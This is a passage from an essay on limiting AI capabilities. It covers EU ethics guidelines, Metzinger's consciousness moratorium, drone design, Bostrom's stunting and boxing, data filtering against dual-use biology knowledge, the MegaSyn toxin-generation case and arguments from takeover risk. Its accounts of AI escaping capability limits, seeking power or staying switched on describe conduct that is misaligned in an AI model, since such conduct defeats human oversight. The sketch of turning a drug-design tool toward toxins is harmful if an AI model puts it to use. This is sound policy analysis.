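In line with its argument, the EGE proposes legal limits on leading people to believe they are dealing with a human being, limits on classifying people by algorithm, and meaningful human control. The idea of meaningful human control came from the debate on weapons, where its proponents meant it to constrain both the development and the use of future systems. The EGE recommends a "precautionary approach" because of the potential misuse of AI, and it wants developers to test systems strictly before release. It also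 holds that people should develop these systems only in ways that serve the global good, as determined by democratic deliberation. That would restrict the purposes of development. A democracy could presumably decide that some capability serves no good purpose, but the group doesn't discuss this.

The EGE concluded that AI was advancing faster than anyone was answering the ethical and legal questions it raised. It noted that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, had gone from not knowing the rules of chess to world-champion level in four hours, and that Google Brain was developing AI that "allegedly" built AI better and faster than humans could. The EGE asked only for faster deliberation, which it called a matter of great urgency, though the same observation could be used to argue for a limit on the pace of AI development.

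The statement also shows how much capability developers would have given up to meet the Parliament's demand for comprehensible computations. According to the EGE, some of the most powerful systems were also the most opaque, and it was impossible to understand exactly how AlphaGo, another game-playing program, had beaten the human Go champion. A developer bound by the Parliament's rule might have had to use a program that played worse. A transparency rule can thus unintentionally limit capabilities, though it stops doing so if researchers learn to explain the stronger methods.

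### The expert group's draft

The Commission set up its 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. The group's coordinator, Smuha (2019), writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that its two tasks were to write ethics guidelines and then recommendations on policy and investment. The group published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) that December, a month after the AI4People paper, and adopted that paper's five principles.

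The expert group did not adopt "capability caution" in its draft. The draft's paragraphs on non-maleficence, headed "Do no Harm", require AI systems to protect people's dignity, integrity, liberty, privacy, safety and security. Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or social, and the examples include discrimination, manipulation and ideological polarisation. Under the draft, developers should pay special attention to vulnerable people, and avoiding harm may extend to animals and the environment. The AI4People paper had also mentioned an arms race and recursive self-improvement under this principle. The expert group moved both to a later section on "critical concerns", but did not include upper limits on capability in either place.

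Most of the critical concerns were about uses of AI: identifying people without their consent, AI that passes for human, scoring of citizens by public authorities, and lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Under the draft, the more autonomy people give a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs, other things being equal.

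The last subsection, on "potential longer-term concerns", comes closest to discussing capability. It gives three examples, explained in footnotes. The first is artificial consciousness, or AI with subjective experience. The group noted that no theory of consciousness was widely accepted, but that artificial consciousness, if possible, could create large amounts of suffering. Research centres in France, the United States and Japan had already announced artificial consciousness as their goal. The second is artificial moral agents, which would form their own moral judgments and act on them, and so might threaten human responsibility and self-determination.

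The remaining example is AI that improves itself recursively and without supervision. Even if its designers carefully gave it human values, nothing would guarantee that it kept them as it improved itself. The group wrote that research in this area should adhere to "safety conditions". The footnote therefore roughly outlines a conditional limit, much like Asilomar principle 22, but it doesn't specify the conditions or what researchers should do if they can't meet them.

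The group called these concerns speculative by nature. Their probability might be very low, but the harm could in some cases be very high, so it recommended keeping them in view and investing in research to reduce the uncertainty. It also mentioned "black swans", events so rare that nobody can compute their probability scientifically. It is hard to justify calling a probability low if nobody can compute it. The recommendation still holds, because a possible disaster is worth studying whether its probability is low or unknown, but a ban would need more support.

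The group opened the subsection by warning that its members had found it "highly controversial" and had not agreed on how far these matters raised concerns. The group asked the public for comments.

### What survived in the final guidelines

The expert group received more than 500 comments on its draft and presented the final text on 8 April 2019, according to the page for the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The final version has four principles instead of five: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. It drops beneficence as a separate principle and replaces "non-maleficence" with "prevention of harm".

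Under the new definition, AI systems should neither cause nor worsen harm, nor otherwise adversely affect human beings. This includes protecting human dignity and mental and physical integrity. Systems must be safe, secure and technically robust, and developers should ensure they are not open to malicious use. The definition also covers harms that arise from unequal power or information, and harms to the natural environment and all living beings. It does not specify a level of capability.

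The clause on malicious use can support an argument for limiting capabilities, but only where safeguards fail. If a system has a dangerous ability and no safeguard can keep malicious users from exploiting it, the developer can satisfy the clause only by removing the ability or withholding the system. This would be true of an open-weight model that anyone can retrain. A developer with good safeguards could comply without reducing the model's abilities.

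The passage on longer-term concerns became shorter. The main text still mentions unknown unknowns and black swans and recommends regular assessment of long-term concerns, but it no longer names any of the draft's examples. Artificial consciousness, moral agents and general intelligence appear only in a footnote, which says that some people consider them long-term concerns and many others think they are unrealistic. The new version omits the explanations of how such systems might suffer or lose their values, and the remark about safety conditions for research.

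The case for shortening the discussion of long-term risk was partly that the risks were speculative and partly that the expert group's members disagreed. Disagreement is a good reason for a committee not to present its views as unanimous, particularly when it hopes companies will endorse its guidelines voluntarily, but that doesn't make it a good reason to think a risk is small. A similar disagreement at Asilomar had led to a warning against strong assumptions, whereas the expert group responded by writing less about the subject.

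Some people also feared that long-term risks would distract from present harms, as Dan Weld had argued about the Asilomar principle. There were many present harms to discuss. Agence Europe's *Prudent guidelines on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* lists lethal weapons, scoring systems and the degree of explanation available among the most controversial questions at the draft stage. The European Commission reported in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that stakeholders had welcomed the guidelines' practical nature and concrete guidance. The draft's long-term subsection was only one paragraph and a few footnotes, so it could hardly have taken much attention from other issues, although a serious programme of research or regulation might have.

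The draft's premise that "all current AI is still domain-specific" was fair in 2018, but general-purpose language models made it untrue within a few years. Regular assessment was therefore sensible advice, and perhaps the most useful part of the passage to survive.

### Metzinger's red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the expert group, criticised the guidelines in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* as soon as they appeared. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reprints part of his article, "Ethics washing made in Europe". He calls the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud", but also the best in the world on the subject. He rejects their central idea of trustworthy AI as conceptual nonsense, arguing that only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

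Metzinger says that he and a colleague were assigned to draw up "red lines", non-negotiable principles about what people in Europe should not do with AI. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand or control. The group's chairman asked him whether they could remove the word "non-negotiable". Then many industry representatives, and other members who wanted a positive vision, insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" as well. Metzinger says that three of the lines were dropped and the others were weakened to "critical concerns".

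Olle Haggstrom (2019), a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, shared Metzinger's disappointment. The two had worked together on text for the guidelines, but without success in the final version. Haggstrom quotes Metzinger's verdict that the legal basis was excellent and the choice of abstract principles at least acceptable, but that the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies "has been destroyed". He agrees with Metzinger that industry cultivates ethical debates to buy time and delay effective regulation.

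Both men were on the losing side, so neither is a neutral witness, but the published texts support part of their account. The long-term passage lost most of its content between December and April. But the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI" was already in the December draft, so the members had probably given up "red lines" there before the public consultation began, and the consultation can't explain that change. It isn't clear from the texts whose pressure did, or whether the members who objected were protecting profits or sincerely thought that guidelines were the wrong place for bans. As for delay, the Commission proposed a binding law, the AI Act, two years later, which is some evidence against the idea that the ethical debate had prevented regulation.

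Even if the group had kept every red line that Metzinger names, Europe would not have had a general limit on AI capabilities. A ban on scoring citizens restricts how AI is used, and the objection to autonomous weapons is to letting a machine choose whom to kill. Only the line against AI that people can't understand or control might have limited capability, and only if greater capability made AI harder to understand or control.

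### A moratorium for the sake of the machines

Metzinger's 2021 paper *Artificial Suffering* proposed something like a capability limit. It called for a worldwide moratorium, until 2050, on all research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. The moratorium was meant to protect the machines themselves from suffering, whereas most arguments for limiting AI are about protecting people.

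A footnote on consciousness in the expert group's draft had already contained the core of the argument. A being that suffers has a moral claim on others, whatever it is made of. Because nobody has an established theory of consciousness, a developer might create a suffering system without noticing. The number of victims could also be very large, since software is easy to copy. It is therefore better not to take the risk until people understand it. Metzinger treated the 2050 end date as provisional because better knowledge might justify lifting the moratorium earlier, extending it, or narrowing it to certain kinds of experience.

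Metzinger's moratorium is an unusual capability limit because it concerns what a system could experience, not what it can do. It would allow a program that surpassed people at every task without feeling anything, but not a much less capable program that could feel pain. Like other capability limits, though, it restricts what developers build. This makes sense because a filter or a ban on misuse protects people from what a system does, but would do nothing for a system that suffers whenever it runs.

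Non-maleficence supports the proposed moratorium better than it supports most limits on AI. A laboratory that decides not to create a suffering machine refrains from harm, and no machine exists to be wronged by that decision. The moratorium would also prevent conscious machines that might have happy lives, but this is a fairly weak objection if duties not to harm are stricter than duties to benefit, as Beauchamp and Childress hold, because the laboratory owes no one a happy life. However, a global moratorium must also stop other laboratories, which requires a further argument for preventing harm by force of law.

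The harder objection is that the ignorance about consciousness that motivates the moratorium also makes it difficult to apply. An inspector could identify laboratories that announce consciousness as their goal, but would find it much harder to say which others "knowingly risk" it. Some theories tie consciousness to the way a system processes information, and researchers who accept such a theory might have to stop work that their sceptical colleagues could continue. The rule would then favour developers who had never thought about consciousness. A regulator could address this by requiring everyone to assess the risk, but it would have to decide which theories to take seriously.

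How much people would lose under the moratorium depends on whether intelligence can exist without consciousness, which is unsettled. If it can, society can forgo conscious machines and still have nearly all the benefits of AI. But if advanced abilities tend to bring consciousness with them, a ban on conscious machines would also limit AI capabilities, and people would lose the benefits of those abilities, including in medicine. A strict ban might also slow the research needed to find out which is true. Metzinger's plan to refine the moratorium as knowledge grows partly addresses this problem, since people can study consciousness in humans and animals without trying to build it. It is unclear whether such studies could ever settle the question for machines.

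## Giving a system no more capability than its task needs

Under the modest reading of capability caution, designers should give a system no more ability than its task requires. This binds only the people who design that system, whereas Metzinger's moratorium would bind every laboratory in the world. Cawthorne and Robbins-van Wynsberghe gave the phrase this meaning in their 2020 paper on healthcare drones, where they suggest that many of the risks of drones come from abilities the drones don't need for their work.

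### From a principle to a cargo hold

Their framework uses a "values hierarchy" to turn an abstract principle into something an engineer can build. The top level is an ethical principle, such as non-maleficence. The next level contains the human values that the principle protects in a given setting, which for healthcare drones include privacy, safety, security and calmness. Each value leads to norms for what people should do or avoid in a particular place to uphold that value. Each norm leads to design requirements specific enough to test.

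Hospital drones will fly over public spaces, and every country has its own laws and customs about watching people there. A drone needs a sensor to land precisely. A camera would work but would also record whoever was below, so to protect privacy, the design might require the drone to land by ultrasonic sonar, which cannot capture personal data. If the drone must have a camera, its software should find and destroy images of faces as it flies.

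A drone that can carry several kilograms of medical supplies can also carry a bomb the size of the one that injured seven soldiers in Venezuela. For security, the paper proposes a cargo hold no bigger than the load requires, a system that will not launch the drone with unauthorised cargo, and geo-fencing, in which software stops the drone from entering forbidden areas. In Denmark, these include the space within 5 km of a public airport or 8 km of a military one.

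Only some of these measures are capability limits in the strict sense. A drone without a camera can't film anyone, whoever controls it, unless someone adds a camera. A geo-fenced drone can still fly to the airport if someone alters its software. Leaving out the camera is like leaving a gap in a language model's knowledge, while geo-fencing is more like training the model to refuse.

The authors used the framework to design a drone that carries blood samples for the Danish health service. For safety and out of capability caution, they kept it under 1.5 kg, which still left room for a useful load. They chose a fixed-wing aircraft because it was the cheapest type and because it always flies forward, whereas a drone with several rotors can loiter. People on the ground can therefore see that the fixed-wing drone is going somewhere.

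The rule doesn't always favour the less capable machine, however. The authors also suggest that a drone should detect people and keep its distance from them, perhaps 50 metres, which takes better sensors than delivering blood does. How much capability a task needs depends on how one describes the task. A drone needs more capability to deliver blood without hitting or frightening anyone than it needs just to deliver blood.

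### What a tailored design costs

Cawthorne and Robbins-van Wynsberghe raise two objections to their own rule. One is that it conflicts with economies of scale. Manufacturers keep prices down by selling one standard product to everybody, and they would lose that saving if they designed a separate drone for each setting. A Danish project predicted that healthcare drones could save 26 million euros a year, and tailored designs would reduce that sum. In a public health service this loss is partly an ethical problem, because the money could have paid for treatment.

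The other objection is paternalism. A designer who removes an ability limits what the owner can do with the machine, and in the extreme case overrides the user's wishes. The paper's answer is that designers have specialised knowledge and should use it in good faith to help people live well by their own standards. This may not satisfy an owner who has found a good use for the missing ability. A better answer, at least for drones, is that most of the people at risk are not the users. People who live under a flight path did not choose the drone and gain nothing from its spare abilities. The paternalism objection is stronger when the risk falls mainly on the buyer.

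### Abilities that arrive together

The drone's designers could leave out the camera and keep the motors, because each ability came from a part they had chosen. The developer of a language model has much less choice. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) says that training on large amounts of varied text gives a model its capabilities "essentially indiscriminately". The paper's example is GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which picked up basic French although its training documents were in English, with only an occasional scrap of French.

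A general-purpose model also has no single task to which a designer could match its abilities. If it may have every ability that some legitimate user needs, the rule excludes very little. Developers can still apply the rule to what they build around the model. In computer security, the principle of least privilege gives a program only the permissions its job requires. A hospital's booking assistant could have access to the appointments calendar but no way to run code, even if the model inside it writes code well. This restricts what the assistant can do without making the model less capable, so the restriction lasts only as long as someone controls what the model is connected to.

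Developers who want to limit the model itself can make it weaker at everything, design it for a different kind of work, or try to remove particular abilities.

### Stunting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the first of these options "stunting" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to a summary published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, Bostrom divides the ways of controlling an advanced AI into two groups. Motivation selection tries to give the AI goals that are in people's interest. Capability control tries to limit what the AI can do. It includes stunting, boxing (confining the AI), incentives, and tripwires (tests that shut the system down if they detect signs of danger). A developer might stunt an AI by running it on slow hardware, giving it little memory, or restricting the information it receives.

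Bostrom saw a dilemma in stunting an AI, or deliberately limiting its capabilities. A participant in an online reading group on his book explained in the discussion *Superintelligence 13: Capability control methods* that it is hard to find a level of stunting at which the AI is useful but can't improve itself. An AI that is stunted too little may find a way to become more intelligent and escape the limit, while one that is stunted too much is just ordinary, weak software.

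How serious this dilemma is depends on the task. A program that books appointments is useful far below the level at which it could redesign itself, but a system meant to do original research in computer science may not be, because its job requires the same skills as self-improvement. The dilemma also assumes that a system's abilities rise and fall together. If developers can lower one ability without affecting the others, they may be able to make a system that is strong at chemistry, say, but poor at writing software. The experiments on training data described below partly answer whether they can do this.

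The notes for the same reading group, *Superintelligence 13*, raise the further difficulty that an unrestricted AI built by a less careful developer may overtake a stunted one, in which case stunting only delays the problem. The notes add that this may be too pessimistic, because a restricted AI might help people reach a more stable situation. Still, a designer who follows the rule can't stop others from ignoring it, which is one reason some people propose limits that bind all developers.

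### Systems that answer but do not act

Another approach is to limit what a system does, however intelligent it is. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns agents, which pursue goals by taking a series of actions. An older proposal is the "oracle", a confined AI that can only answer questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that oracles are not particularly safe, because people could fall into traps, be manipulated by the answers or come to depend on them. It still considers them strictly safer than general AIs, and people can add further precautions.

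Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) revived the idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would explain the world from observations, whereas present-day systems learn to imitate or please people. One part would generate theories to explain the data, the other would answer questions using those theories, and both would keep track of uncertainty. Researchers could use it to speed up their work. It could also act as a guardrail for an agent by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm, so that people can block the action if the risk is too high.

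This proposal limits a system's agency but hardly limits its knowledge. A Scientist AI could in principle know far more than any person, so its designers would avoid one half of Bostrom's dilemma, because they would not need to make it stupid to make it safe. But someone could ask the system what to do next, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again, and a short program could do all of this automatically. The combination would be an agent, even though the designers had built only a system that answers questions. The design therefore protects people better from goals the system might develop by itself than from a user with bad goals.

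In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues rank AI systems by how much control the user hands over. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and how many steps to take, and at the highest it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people grow with each transfer of control. They oppose building systems at the highest level but do not object to agents with less autonomy.

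Removing an agent's means of running code reduces its capabilities, while requiring it to wait for a person's approval leaves them unchanged and makes it safer only if the person pays attention. People who approve hundreds of routine actions a day may stop reading them. Limiting autonomy also makes an agent less useful, since much of its value lies in the work that nobody has to supervise. As with the drone, whether a task needs full autonomy may depend on who is describing it.

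### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering the training data comes closest to leaving the camera off the drone. O'Brien and colleagues built a filter with two stages, a blocklist of terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology, and a small classifier trained to tell worrying biology from the ordinary kind. The strict version of the filter used only the blocklist. The milder version, which they used only for the last 50 billion training tokens, passed the documents that the blocklist caught to the classifier. The milder version removed about 5 per cent of the documents in that phase, compared with 9 per cent for the strict version. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

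The standard test of this knowledge can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models kept their abilities in unrelated subjects, but O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

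Rathi and Radford looked more closely at how filtering affects neighbouring subjects. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared filtering whole documents with filtering single tokens, which can target one revealing sentence in an otherwise harmless document. In token filtering, the training process either ignores the marked tokens when it adjusts the model or hides them from the model. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the models' ability in biology less than document filtering did.

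Their largest models scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss on questions about biology, other sciences or the humanities. Rathi and Radford also calculated that an ordinary model could match their largest token-filtered model on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the filtered model's training compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

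Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in their protein models, and report that another 2026 study found it in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. This is encouraging, because a safeguard that weakened as models grew would be of little use. But all these models are far smaller than frontier models. A much larger model may be better at using what the filter left in to work out what it removed, and these experiments could not test that.

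Maiwald and colleagues found some leakage of this kind. Their largest filtered model had no viral proteins in its training data. They trained it further on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed. This closed 63 per cent of the gap with the original unfiltered model in predictions for viral proteins, and 33 per cent on a separate set of viral tests.

### What filtering leaves in place

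Filtering works less well on behaviour than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to trick into bad behaviour. They hypothesise that the difference arises because knowing how to modify a virus takes precise facts found in few documents, whereas being rude or complying with a harmful request takes no special knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

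The rule that a system should have no more capability than its task needs favours removing only the dangerous part of a subject, but filtering seems to work best when it removes the whole subject. Rathi and Radford's models lost medical ability, which is one of the things people most want from AI. Their token filter shows that developers can filter more precisely, at least when separating medicine from biology. Knowledge of how to defend against a virus is probably much harder to separate from knowledge of how to make it worse.

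Filtered models can still use dangerous information that someone supplies. To test defences against this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. Circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, largely prevented the models from using the abstracts. But no defence or combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

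On a developer's own servers, the same weakness can be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train one model without the dangerous knowledge and give trusted users a database of it. A virologist would then have more capability than a member of the public using the same model. Maiwald and colleagues describe a related technique that concentrates the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model's parameters during training. The developer can then delete those parameters from the public version and keep them in a version for approved users. Both arrangements fit capability to the user's work, so they come closer to the drone designers' rule than a single model for everyone does.

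Retraining an open-weight model to undo a filter takes data as well as computing, and the data may be much harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the harmless dataset and tests they used cost more than 200,000 dollars to make, and that a dangerous dataset might be harder to assemble. In the protein case the data are mostly public, so this obstacle hardly exists. The same filter can therefore be much harder to undo in one field than in another, depending on who holds the data.

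### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Deciding whether to remove an ability means comparing the harm prevented with the benefit lost. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and express it as the product of two ratios:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (chance of catching a misuse ÷ chance of catching a legitimate use) × (average effect on misuses caught ÷ average effect on uses caught)

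(They define the second ratio the other way up in their prose, but a high value is good in their formula and the rest of their argument.) The product of the two ratios is the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost. Ignoring the cost of running it, an intervention does more good than harm when this product is above 1.

Suppose that the benefit from a model's legitimate uses is ten times the harm from its misuses, so the Value Ratio is 0.1. A filter on the model's outputs stops 80 per cent of misuse and 2 per cent of legitimate use, so its Targetedness Ratio is 40 and the product of the two ratios is 4. Removing the ability from the model stops 95 per cent of misuse but also half of legitimate use, so its Targetedness Ratio is 1.9 and the product is 0.19. Removal prevents more harm than the filter, but it is a mistake because the benefit lost is greater than the harm prevented.

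If the misuses would do 100 times as much harm as the uses do good, the filter still has the higher product, 4,000 against 190. But with uses worth 100 units and misuses doing 10,000 units of harm, removal has the larger net gain, 9,450 against 7,998. The blunter intervention can therefore be better when the possible harm is very large, even if its ratio is lower. A developer can use the ratio to judge whether an intervention is worth having, but not to choose between two.

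Anderljung and Hazell think that restrictions on capability, in their broad sense of the term, tend to be blunt because they apply long before any harm occurs. A question about the best ways to hack a network may come from a criminal or from the person whose job is to protect it, and the model's developer usually can't tell which. Someone who intervenes after the output has been used has more facts to go on. Law enforcement mostly works this way, punishing crimes after people commit them.

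They name three conditions that make restricting a capability more likely to be justified: measures at later stages don't work well enough, the harm from misuse is large, and the capability can be restricted with little effect on legitimate use. Nuclear weapons meet the first condition because they are so hard to defend against once someone has them. Software made to produce fake nude images of real people meets the third because it has little legitimate use.

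### The toxin case

Their toxin prediction example is a harder test. In 2021, two researchers were working with MegaSyn, a program that designs molecules for new drugs. It normally rewards a molecule for its expected biological activity and penalises it for expected toxicity. The researchers changed the penalty to a reward by swapping a 1 and a 0, then ran the program for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook. It listed more than 40,000 toxins, including some it predicted would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

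The first two conditions seem to hold. An attacker could use a chemical weapon almost anywhere, so defence is difficult, and punishment comes too late for the victims. The harm could be severe enough to justify a burdensome safeguard even if drug discovery does more good overall.

Removing the ability fails on the third condition. MegaSyn has to predict toxicity to avoid it, and without that ability it would design worse and more dangerous drugs. A rule limiting it to the capabilities its task needs would therefore leave the hazardous one in place. Limiting capability this way reduces danger only when the danger comes from abilities the task doesn't require, as with the drone's camera.

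Anderljung and Hazell therefore recommend controlling access. The owner would keep the program on its own servers, block any output above a set level of toxicity, approve exceptions for researchers who work on antidotes, and keep a log for the police. These are mostly use restrictions in the narrower sense. They also would not reliably prevent misuse, because the researchers built MegaSyn from public data and software and others could do the same. Anderljung and Hazell reply that it is still worth reducing the number of people who could cause harm. They expect measures outside AI, such as checks by the companies that synthesise chemicals to order, to matter even more. This seems right, because someone has to make a toxin before it can harm anyone.

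### Limits that leak

Any of these limits could fail, and some critics doubt that any limit on capability could be known to be safe. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, argues that no "bright line" separates capability limits that guarantee good outcomes from those that don't.

Jilk's paper includes a mathematical proof that no general procedure can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will always stay within a given standard of behaviour. He treats an agent as a program that receives perceptions and chooses actions, and a standard as the set of all acceptable histories of perceptions and actions. The result follows from Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can reliably tell whether other programs have a given behavioural property, unless all of them have it or none do. Some individual agents can still be verified, and Jilk observes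 that this is easy for an agent that never does anything. Simple systems are generally easier to check than complex ones, which is a reason to give a system less capability.

The objection to capability limits is that nobody can identify a level of ability below which everything is sure to go well. People care about what happens in the world, so a designer could guarantee a good outcome only by predicting every consequence of what the system does. Designers cannot do this because our knowledge of physics is incomplete, many physical processes are chaotic, and human reactions are even harder to predict.

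This is a convincing argument against guarantees of safety. But it also applies to kitchen knives and aspirin, and people still care how sharp or strong those are. A speed limit of 30 km/h saves lives even though driving below it can be fatal. Jilk himself is criticising the language of certainty. He accepts that designers can improve the odds, and that there may be some grounds for thinking one design safer than another, though he expects these to be limited too. It can also be fairly clear whether a system has a particular ability, even if no clear line separates safe systems from unsafe ones. A drone without a camera can't film anyone, though it could still fall and injure someone.

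An imperfect limit can do harm, though, if people rely on it too much. Suppose that filtering halves the chance that any given user will misuse a model, and that the developer therefore releases the weights to three times as many people. If the new users are like the old ones, there will be 50% more misuse than without the filter. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard and that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data that would restore the missing abilities.

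## Does the duty to do no harm justify a ceiling?

Developers can filter a model's training data and control who has access to the model, but both measures can fail, and some people conclude that nobody should build the most dangerous abilities at all. An argument for this from the duty to do no harm might go as follows:

1. AI above some level of capability would expose everyone to a risk of grave and irreversible harm.
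2. Most people have not consented to this risk.
3. Use restrictions cannot make the risk small enough.
4. It is wrong to impose such a risk on people who have not consented to it.
5. Therefore, nobody should build AI above that level.

The first three premises are factual, and the fourth applies the duty to do no harm to risk. The conclusion is about what developers should not do. An argument for a legal ceiling needs a further premise, that governments should stop developers who build such AI anyway.

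### A risk that nobody can measure

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, bases the first premise on three claims: people can build a machine far better than themselves at the skills needed to take over the world, they may do so fairly soon, and the machine may pursue other goals at people's expense unless they align its goals with human values. He considers the claim about timing the most open to dispute. The claim about goals rests partly on theoretical arguments that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that most goals are easier to reach for a system that gains resources and stays switched on. It also rests on experiments in which current models behaved badly despite their developers' efforts.

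These claims make the risk plausible but don't establish its size. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to humanity's survival or that it poses none (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), many people put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. Häggström thinks the current risk is well into double digits. These are judgements, and there is no record of past cases to check them against.

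The absence of a disaster so far is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Häggström compares the release of GPT-4 in 2023 with the first test of an atomic bomb in 1945. Physicists on the bomb project thought it very unlikely that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but they wrote in their report that further work on the subject was "highly desirable". OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources without help, and that the risks needed further research. Both projects went ahead and the world survived, but it probably would have survived even if the risk had been 5%.

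A weak form of the first premise therefore holds. There is some risk of the gravest kind, and nobody knows how large it is. Whether that is enough to justify a ceiling depends on how people should act when they can't measure a risk.

### Jonas and the bad prognosis

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave an influential answer in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, explains that Jonas thought modern technology had outgrown traditional ethics because its effects now reach far into the future, many are irreversible, and people can no longer predict them. Jonas therefore proposed a "heuristics of fear", in which people imagine what they could lose to learn what they must protect. When forecasts differ, they should listen to the ones "that warn [of] catastrophe".

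The Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes Jonas's rule that the existence or essence of "man as a whole" must never be a stake in "the hazards of action". The rule still permits some risks, so a company may gamble with its own money, and perhaps a mountaineer with her own life.

Jonas derived this rule from a theory of nature in which life has a purpose and its continuation is good in itself. Guillaume thinks the derivation is close to circular, and that Jonas never established the rational metaphysics it depends on. But people can accept the rule without the theory if they believe that human extinction would be far worse than most other losses and that nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

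A more serious problem is that both building and not building superintelligence may have a bad prognosis. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) replies to the slogan that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. He says one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since disease and ageing will kill everyone now alive. This reply doesn't defeat Jonas's rule, because the deaths of individuals, however many, do not end humanity as long as others are born. Bostrom's other point, that advanced AI might protect humanity from engineered pandemics or other dangers to its survival, is harder to answer. If both building and not building put humanity at stake, the rule forbids both, and people have to compare the two risks after all.

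### Joy's relinquishment

In a 2000 essay for *Wired*, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, including robots as intelligent as people, which he thought might be possible by about 2030. The products of all three technologies might copy themselves, so a single accident could keep spreading, unlike the explosion of a bomb. Companies were also developing these technologies for profit, whereas nuclear weapons had been largely the work of governments.

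A summary published by IATP, an agricultural policy institute, quotes Joy's conclusion that "the only realistic alternative I see" is relinquishment. He meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous, and even the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. This is a capability limit in the full sense, because the dangerous technologies would not exist to be misused.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight would be better than relinquishment. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, by a founder of the transhumanist magazine *Extropy*, called global relinquishment obviously unrealistic. Whether restraint is practicable matters a great deal for a law but less for a single developer's duty. A chemist may not sell poison to a murderer just because another shop would. But if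 the murderer would get the same poison elsewhere, the chemist's refusal saves nobody, and a person who cares more about saving lives than about staying blameless will want to do something else as well.

Joy's argument also depends on whether a technology has beneficial uses. People lose little by giving up a weapon that has no other use. Advanced AI is more like genetic engineering, where the same knowledge serves both medicine and attack, so relinquishing it means giving up the benefits too. Anyone who argues for doing so needs a reason to treat those benefits as less important than the harm.

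### Causing harm and failing to help

The usual argument for a ceiling is that duties not to harm are stricter than duties to benefit. Most people think it worse to poison a stranger than to fail to donate the money that would have saved one. A laboratory that does not build a very capable AI fails to provide the cures the AI might have discovered, but if it builds the AI and the AI kills people, the laboratory has killed them. On this view, the laboratory should give more weight to deaths from AI than to the same number of deaths from cancer during a delay.

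This asymmetry supports restraint by developers better than it supports a legal ceiling. Suppose someone blocks the road while a driver is bringing medicine to a dying patient. That person has done more than fail to help, because they stopped help that was coming. A government that forbids others to build AI is in a similar position towards the patients the AI would have saved, so it can't dismiss their deaths as a mere failure to help.

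The government can argue in its defence that police may stop an ambulance that seems about to run into a crowd, even if they aren't certain it will. But this defence works only if the danger to the crowd is serious enough compared with the danger to the patient. The government therefore has to weigh harms on both sides, whereas the asymmetry makes the developer's case easier.

### Consent

Häggström begins his paper with a family in a taxi. A bridge ahead is starting to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks the head of an AI company has even more reason for restraint, because nobody knows the probability of disaster and all of humanity is at risk. The driver also asked his passengers first, whereas AI companies have not asked the people they put at risk.

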